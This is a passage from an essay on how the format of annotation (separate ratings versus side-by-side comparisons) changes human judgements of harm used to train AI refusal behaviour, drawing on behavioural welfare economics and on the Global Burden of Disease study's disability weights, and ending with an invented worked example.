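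Even a complete order would not show how much worse the larger harm is, but the developer can also apply the unanimity test to sizes, accepting only what both formats support. Suppose the harm has a scope elasticity of 0.05 in separate ratings and 0.60 in comparisons. Harm to 5,000 people is then 100^0.05 ≈ 1.26 times as bad as harm to 50 according to the ratings, and 100^0.60 ≈ 15.8 times as bad according to the comparisons. If a system has to choose between certain harm to 50 people and a risk of harm to 5,000, the risk is worse under both formats when its probability is above 79 per cent, and less bad under both when its probability is below 6 per cent. Between these probabilities the formats disagree, so the two options are left unranked.

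A developer can reduce the number of pairs the ordering leaves unranked by excluding some answers. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options, such as those of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing a road. Similarly, the developer could drop a score if the annotator cannot say afterwards how many people the harm affected. An annotator who read the number correctly but could not tell whether it was large is a harder case, because she did not misunderstand the information she was given.

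The developer could also ask annotators which of their own conflicting answers to respect. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that this can settle the conflict, because the annotators' reply is another choice that depends on the conditions under which they make it. Asking whether to respect that choice would raise the same problem.

Another approach is to look only at people whose answers do not depend on the format. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses Jacob Goldin's distinction between people who choose the same thing whatever the default option is and people who go along with the default. If most of the annotators who rank the fire and the water the same way in every format think the water is worse, the developer might guess that the others would agree on reflection. But the consistent annotators may have different values from the others. Sunstein adds that consistent people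 can be wrong, for instance by being unrealistically optimistic. He also defends a presumption in favour of people's informed choices only when those choices are about their own lives, so the presumption does not cover harms to strangers.

### What to do when the ordering is silent

An AI system that has to act may get no guidance from the ordering. It could defer to a person, ask for more information or take a cautious option.

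Deferring to an official makes someone accountable for the decision, but it does not avoid the choice of format. One official who sees the fire and the water on the same screen will compare them, while two officials who each see only one will judge them separately. The system should at least tell them that people's answers depend on whether they see the cases together or apart. Deferring also takes time, and more people may drink the water in the meantime.

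Asking for more information helps when the missing information is about the harms. If the system learns that the water will also kill some of the people who drink it, annotators might judge B worse in both formats. Asking more annotators the same questions would probably reproduce the conflict. A system talking to a user can sometimes ask what she needs the answer for. If she wants to know how much the burned workers are suffering, she does not need a ranking.

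A cautious system would look for an option that isn't rated very bad in either format. An agency with enough inspectors could send some to the factory and some to the waterworks. Suppose this leaves a harm that scores 60 in both formats. The worst score is then 60, compared with 80 for the fire and 90 for the water. But comparing the worst scores again assumes that the formats share a common unit. The ordering alone supports splitting the inspectors only if the result scores below both A and B in both formats. The system also has to count the harm that follows from doing nothing, so refusing to act is not automatically cautious.

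### If there is nothing to be uncertain about

The main objection to assigning probabilities to formats is that there may be no fact about which one is right. A person can be 70 per cent sure that a coin in a closed box shows heads, because it shows either heads or tails. On the strong constructed-preference view, an annotator has no opinion about the fire and the water until someone asks her. It would then make no sense to assign a probability of 0.7 to the comparison matching her earlier opinion, because she didn't have one.

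Her preference would be indeterminate rather than uncertain. Uncertainty requires a correct answer that people do not know, and there would be no correct answer about what she prefers, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

The objection rules out the hidden-value model, which assumes that a value exists before the question is asked. It does not affect Bernheim and Rangel's ordering. They argue that a planner can be guided by choices as such, whether or not those choices reflect anything deeper. Bernheim describes the approach as defining welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying objectives.

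The developer can still use probabilities despite this objection if they are about some other fact. She might be uncertain which format comes closer to what annotators would think after learning more and reflecting, or to how bad the harms really are, if morality has correct answers. Neither requires the annotator to have had a view beforehand. But the developer has to say which fact she means, because the probability may be different for each. There may also be no single answer to what annotators would think on reflection, since someone who starts by imagining one burned worker might reach a different conclusion from someone who starts with the number of people who drank the water.

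A defender of probabilities might also argue that the developer can safely act as if there were a fact about which judgement is the real preference. Suppose she gives a 20 per cent chance to the separate ratings being right, 40 per cent to the comparison being right, and 40 per cent to there being no fact. If no choice could be a mistake when there is no fact, that possibility gives her no reason to favour either harm, so she can ignore it and give the comparison a probability of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. But other things could still matter if there were no fact, such as whether the people affected would accept the way she decided.

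The most important practical difference is whether further research is worth paying for. Suppose that the system must let either the fire or the contamination happen, that comparison has a probability of 1/2, and that the two scales share a unit. Its best option is to let the fire happen, with an expected harm of 60. If it could first learn which format was right, it would accept the contamination, at 55, when the separate ratings were right, and the fire, at 40, when the comparison was. The expected harm would then be:

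0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 40 = 47.5

If there is a fact about which format is right, learning it would reduce the expected harm by 12.5 points, which could justify an expensive experiment. If there isn't, no experiment can reveal the right format, but research could still correct misunderstandings or show how a different question would change people's answers.

Under uncertainty, an average of the answers from the two formats is an estimate, and the developer should change the weights when new evidence comes in. The average is only a compromise between two ways of asking if the preference is indeterminate, and a weight of one half then needs a defence on other grounds, such as fairness. Calling this compromise the expected harm would be misleading, because the developer chose the weights rather than estimating them from evidence.

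Both can apply to the same judgement, because an annotator may have had a view beforehand on which harm is worse but not on how much worse. The developer could then be confident about the order, looking for better evidence where she was unsure of it, but treat the whole range of sizes as open. If a risk of harm to 5,000 people had a probability between 6 and 79 per cent, she could not learn from more annotation what the system should do.

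## Grounds on which an AI developer could choose a format

A developer may still have a good reason to rely on one format even if she cannot learn from further annotation how much numbers should count. She could choose the format whose answers are more coherent or more stable, or the one that gives annotators the information they need. She could also ask annotators which of their answers they stand by, or choose the format that is harder to manipulate or that she can best defend in public. The format each ground favours depends a good deal on how she tests for it.

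In an invented case, annotators score from 0 to 100 how bad it is that a chemical leak makes people ill. Those who see only one leak give an average of 74 if 50 people fall ill and 78 if 5,000 do. Those who see both leaks give averages of 52 and 88.

### Coherence and stability

Coherence requires that a person's judgements do not contradict each other or the principles she accepts. Coherence seems to favour comparison, because an annotator who sees both leaks can notice a conflict between her scores and correct it. But people can make their answers consistent without having a settled view, as the students who priced unpleasant noises did.

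Checking for cycles is another test of coherence that favours separate ratings for an equally poor reason. An annotator who compares three leaks in pairs can judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so random answers produce one a quarter of the time. Separate scores never form a cycle, even if the annotator enters them at random.

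Annotators who had no preferences before the question can still construct coherent ones, with either a flat or a steep response to numbers.

Stability on retest assumes more, namely a preference that lasts from one occasion to the next and that each answer measures with some error. Comparisons are fairly stable. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, asked people which of two patients was healthier, and about 7 per cent of respondents saw the same pair in the first and fifteenth questions. They picked the same patient 75 per cent of the time when the order on the page was the same and 73 per cent when it was reversed, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Both questions came in one survey, though, so some people may have remembered their first answer.

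It is harder to say whether comparisons are more stable than ratings, because the result depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose an annotator's scores in both formats vary around the averages above with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer could measure stability by how often a repeated score falls within 15 points of the first, or by how often both attempts rank the same leak first.

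| | One leak in view | Both leaks in view |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated score within 15 points | 71% | 71% |
| Same leak scores higher both times | 52% | 99% |

The annotator is equally consistent in both formats by the first measure. By the second, her separate ratings look like guesswork, because noise often hides a gap of 4 points but almost never hides one of 36. A developer who uses the second measure therefore favours the format in which ratings change more with the numbers, even if the developer means only to test reliability.

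### Information and endorsement

If a real preference is the one a person would have after learning the relevant facts, the better format supplies those facts. Comparison supplies only one, the size of the other leak. A separate rating can supply more if the form also gives the typical number of victims and the smallest and largest on record. This ground therefore favours a separate rating with background information over either of the original formats. If annotators in both formats receive the same background, comparison adds little information.

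*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much a mistaken belief can matter in training from human feedback. An annotator compares two drives, one along the edge of a cliff and one by a longer route away from it. If she wrongly believes that the car will drive perfectly after training, she will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on her preference may go over the edge. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences by priming their beliefs about what the system being trained could do.

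With leaks, a developer takes a side even by calling the number of victims relevant, since a follower of Taurek would deny that it should affect the judgement. The developer can partly avoid this by giving annotators background on every feature of the leak, including how long the illness lasts and how many people recover, and letting them decide what matters.

The developer could also show annotators both sets of their own answers and ask which they endorse. This assumes that a person's real preference is the one they accept on reflection. Annotators will probably endorse the answers they gave when comparing, but partly because this question also makes them look at the two leaks together.

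A fairer version would ask about the method before showing any scores. The developer would explain that the scores will help an AI system decide when to refuse a request, and ask annotators whether the scores should come from people who see one leak or people who see several. Annotators could also answer that each method suits a different purpose. The developer can then show them their scores and check whether they change their minds.

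A developer should be wary if an annotator endorses judgements too easily. In the choice-blindness experiment, many people defended a response they had rejected. The developer could test for this by mixing in a few scores that the annotator never gave, and telling her about them afterwards. If she endorses those as readily as her own, her endorsement is weak evidence for either format.

### Manipulation and public reasons

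A developer could choose a format for its resistance to manipulation, meaning that whoever writes the question has little power over the answer. This matters most if annotators construct their preferences as they answer. In a comparison, the writer can make a leak that harms 500 people look minor by pairing it with one that harms 50,000, or serious by pairing it with one that harms 5. She cannot do this with a separate rating, so resistance to manipulation favours separate ratings, although she still controls the wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13 per cent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to requests that differed only slightly in wording. Pairing the leaks at random removes most of the writer's extra power over comparisons, but she still chooses which leaks can be paired.

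Public justifiability requires reasons that the developer could give openly to the people her system affects, including those who disagree. This ground assumes very little about real preferences, because the answer gets its authority from how people reached it. It probably favours comparison when the scores control refusals. The developer would find it hard to explain to 5,000 people that their safety counted for barely more than that of 50 others because no annotator ever saw the two numbers together.

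The reasons a developer can give in public for choosing a format also depend on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have authority to decide. Authority requires that the annotators represent the wider population and that the developer agrees to be bound by their answers. A developer who gives annotators authority but picks the format after reading their answers isn't really bound, because she could overrule them through her choice of format without changing any scores.

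### Choosing a format for its results

A developer may favour comparison because it produces the answers she thinks are right. Her reasoning is circular if she then treats those answers as a finding about annotators.

1. The developer believes that harm to 5,000 people is much worse than harm to 50.
2. She accepts a format only if its answers agree with this.
3. The answers she keeps will therefore agree with her, whatever annotators think.
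4. So they are no evidence that annotators share her view.

If a developer chooses the format to get scores that match her own views, she replaces the annotators' ethics with hers, even though they gave every score. She does the same if she chooses the format fairly but then dismisses annotators whose scores differ from her own.

A developer can sometimes judge a format by its results without circular reasoning. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal preferences as those that lead to the best-performing system after training, but in their tasks a known reward defines "best". To apply this standard to leaks, a developer would already have to know how much the number of victims should count.

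A developer can check a ground for circularity by asking whether it would still favour the same format if the results had been reversed. If separate ratings had differed sharply, at 52 and 88, and comparative ratings had barely differed, at 74 and 78, a developer who chose comparison because it informs people should still choose it and accept the similar ratings. If she would instead say that seeing two leaks had confused the annotators, information was not her real reason.

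The test also applies to choosing annotators. The more consistent annotators that Ghafouri and colleagues studied also saw more harm, so dropping the inconsistent ones tends to make a system more cautious. A developer who drops them for being inconsistent should ask whether she would still have dropped them if that had made the system more permissive.

People are not very reliable judges of what they would have done, so it is better for the developer to write down her choice of format, and her reasons, before she collects any data. If she already has the data, a colleague can describe to her how each format works without revealing which scores it produced.

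The test should allow some appeals to results. If annotators said that 5,000 illnesses were better than 50, any developer would suspect that they had misread the form, and she could confirm this by asking them. She would be judging their answers by a standard they accept. Answers that barely change with the number of illnesses are different, because some people would defend them.

The developer might reply that she is entitled to her ethics. She believes that numbers matter, she is responsible for what her system does, and she sees no reason to let an accident of survey design decide the matter. This is a good reply, but it justifies a rule rather than a format. She could write the rule as:

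badness of a leak = badness for one person × (number of people)^b

and publish the value of b she has chosen. If b is 1, every victim counts equally. Critics can then argue with the number, and she can change it without collecting new annotations. But she cannot present it as something she measured.

Coyne reports that the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, wrote openly that they were "aligning to our preferences". The opposite fault, which Coyne calls misattribution, is to describe annotators as an independent source while designers keep control. This can make responsibility for harm seem to pass to the annotators when most of it remains with the designers. For politically controversial questions, Coyne would prefer the developer to seek binding input from the community. The developer could ask a representative group of people what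 b should be, if she commits to their answer beforehand.

### How the Global Burden of Disease study changed its method

Public health has a large precedent for combining a rule about numbers with survey answers about severity. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project, estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Part of the total is the time people spend living with a condition:

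years lived with disability = number of people with the condition × disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If a condition has a weight of 0.2, 1,000 people who live with it for a year lose 200 healthy years in total, and 100,000 people lose 20,000. The formula makes the scope elasticity 1, regardless of how survey respondents react to large numbers.

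The weights have to come from somebody's judgement. The 1996 version relied on a panel of ten medical experts, according to *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014). The 2010 version used surveys of the public. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports that 30,230 people took part, about half of them online and the rest in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Each respondent read short descriptions of two people with different, randomly chosen conditions and said which person was healthier.

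Salomon and colleagues had several reasons for the change. Critics had objected to relying on health professionals, who might have been thinking of other illnesses their patients often have. People with little or no schooling could understand the new question. And in a democracy, the public's views are relevant to comparisons that guide public policy. These reasons would have applied whatever the resulting weights, so the choice does well on the reversed-result test.

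But comparisons alone could not produce the weights. They put the conditions in order and roughly space them out, but they do not show how close any of them is to death. The researchers had to convert comparison scores into weights, which they did by fitting a straight line on a log-odds scale. Two invented lines show how much depends on this step:

| Comparison score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
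| Weight if log-odds = −3 + 1.5 × score | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Weight if log-odds = −4 + 2 × score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Both lines fit the same choices, but the mildest condition counts more than twice as much under the first.

To fix the line, Salomon and colleagues added population health equivalence questions, which ask people to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a disease. If someone thinks that preventing 1,000 early deaths does as much good as preventing N cases of a lifelong illness, and each case counts equally, then:

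disability weight = 1,000 / N

An N of 5,000 gives a weight of 0.2. Only one of the four versions of the online survey included these questions, and they covered 30 of the 220 conditions. The household respondents therefore helped to rank the conditions, but their answers did not affect how any condition compared with death. Of the people who took the online survey, 93 per cent had higher education, compared with 4 per cent of the household sample in Bangladesh and 1 per cent in Tanzania.

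When Haagsma and colleagues repeated the method in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden in 2013, answers to the second type of question changed little with the number of people affected. Respondents chose between preventing 1,000 rapid deaths and preventing a lifelong illness in 1,500 to 10,000 people. Someone who gives an illness a weight of 0.3 should prevent the deaths when 1,500 people would have the illness, since 0.3 × 1,500 is 450, but should prevent the illness when 10,000 would. Yet between the lowest and highest numbers, the share choosing to prevent the illness rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues set these answers aside and tied their weights to the 2010 ones. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a later study, also used an earlier scale, although its respondents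 were fairly consistent when they repeated comparisons.

The question asked which programme produced the greater overall health benefit, so the number of people was plainly part of what respondents had to judge. Rejecting their answers because they barely responded to numbers was therefore less circular than it looks. The answers also barely distinguished between mild and severe illnesses, which would have been a reason to distrust them even if they had responded strongly to numbers. If they had distinguished well between illnesses and failed only to respond to numbers, it would have been much harder to reject them without assuming the formula they were supposed to support.

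In *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, Nord (2013) argues that the new method compares all conditions by "health", which has no clear meaning as a single quantity. People tend to call someone with a fever ill but not someone who is blind, so asking who is healthier probably biases comparisons between illnesses and physical disabilities. He also argues that nobody has validated how the method converts choices into weights, or explained it well enough for readers to judge whether the results are plausible.

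The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20, while the weight for acute low back pain rose from 0.06 to 0.27, so blindness went from counting as ten times as bad as back pain to counting as less bad. Salomon and colleagues accept that asking about health instead of welfare may explain part of the fall for blindness. These changes cannot be attributed entirely to the format, because the study also changed the respondents, the descriptions and the meaning of the scale.

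Nord also thinks the study overstates how much countries agree. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But these correlations concern only the comparisons, and Salomon and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs between illness and death. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) later used paired comparisons in a poor community in Cape Town. The weights there differed significantly from the 2010 weights, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*.

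### A worked choice

A developer who changes from ratings to comparisons can avoid some of these problems by changing only one thing at a time. Suppose she wants harm scores that help an AI system decide when to refuse requests that could lead to a chemical leak. (All the results below are invented.)

She first writes down what the judgements will be used for. Refusals trade one group's risk against another's, so she gives the most weight to public justifiability and information. She also decides in advance that if a leak's score depends heavily on what appears next to it, she will use the comparisons only to rank leaks.

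She then recruits 600 members of the public and randomly assigns half to each format. Everyone scores the same leaks on the same scale and is told how many people such leaks usually affect. A week later, they score some of the leaks again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can be informative. They also found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so she cannot screen people by those traits instead of repeating items.

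The averages are the ones given at the start, so the conflict between the formats is:

(88 − 52) − (78 − 74) = 32 points

Scores change equally little when repeated in either format, and both groups had the same background information, so neither stability nor information favours either format. Comparison scores are open to manipulation through the choice of what appears alongside an item, which counts against them. The leak that harms 5,000 people scores 88 alone but 61 next to one that harms 50,000. Before seeing any scores, 58 per cent of annotators say that refusals should depend on side-by-side judgements, and 17 per cent prefer separate judgements.

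She plans to use comparisons to decide which of two leaks is worse, but not how much worse. To decide how much worse, she adopts a rule that every illness counts equally. Three requests show the difference this makes. In the first two columns of results, the score is the probability of a leak multiplied by the average rating.

| Request | Separate ratings | Side-by-side ratings | Expected illnesses under the rule |
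|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance that 50 people fall ill | 7.4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| B: 9% chance that 5,000 people fall ill | 7.0 | 7.9 | 450 |
| C: 50% chance that 50 people fall ill | 37 | 26 | 25 |

The rule ranks B as the most dangerous request, while separate ratings rank it as the least dangerous and side-by-side ratings put it above A but far below C. If she had adopted the side-by-side ratings because they vary with the size of the harm, her system would have treated C as more than three times as bad as B, which she does not believe. She decided on the rule herself, and would have chosen the same one if the two formats had swapped results.

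She publishes both sets of ratings, her plan, the rule, and a list of test requests that the system now refuses or allows because of the rule. She says that annotators judged the larger leak worse, and that the company decided how much worse. She can also show how much each decision depends on the rule. With the formula for badness above, B ranks above A whenever b exceeds about 0.02, but above C only when b exceeds about 0.37. Someone who thinks that numbers matter only a little would still agree with her about A and B, but could disagree about C.
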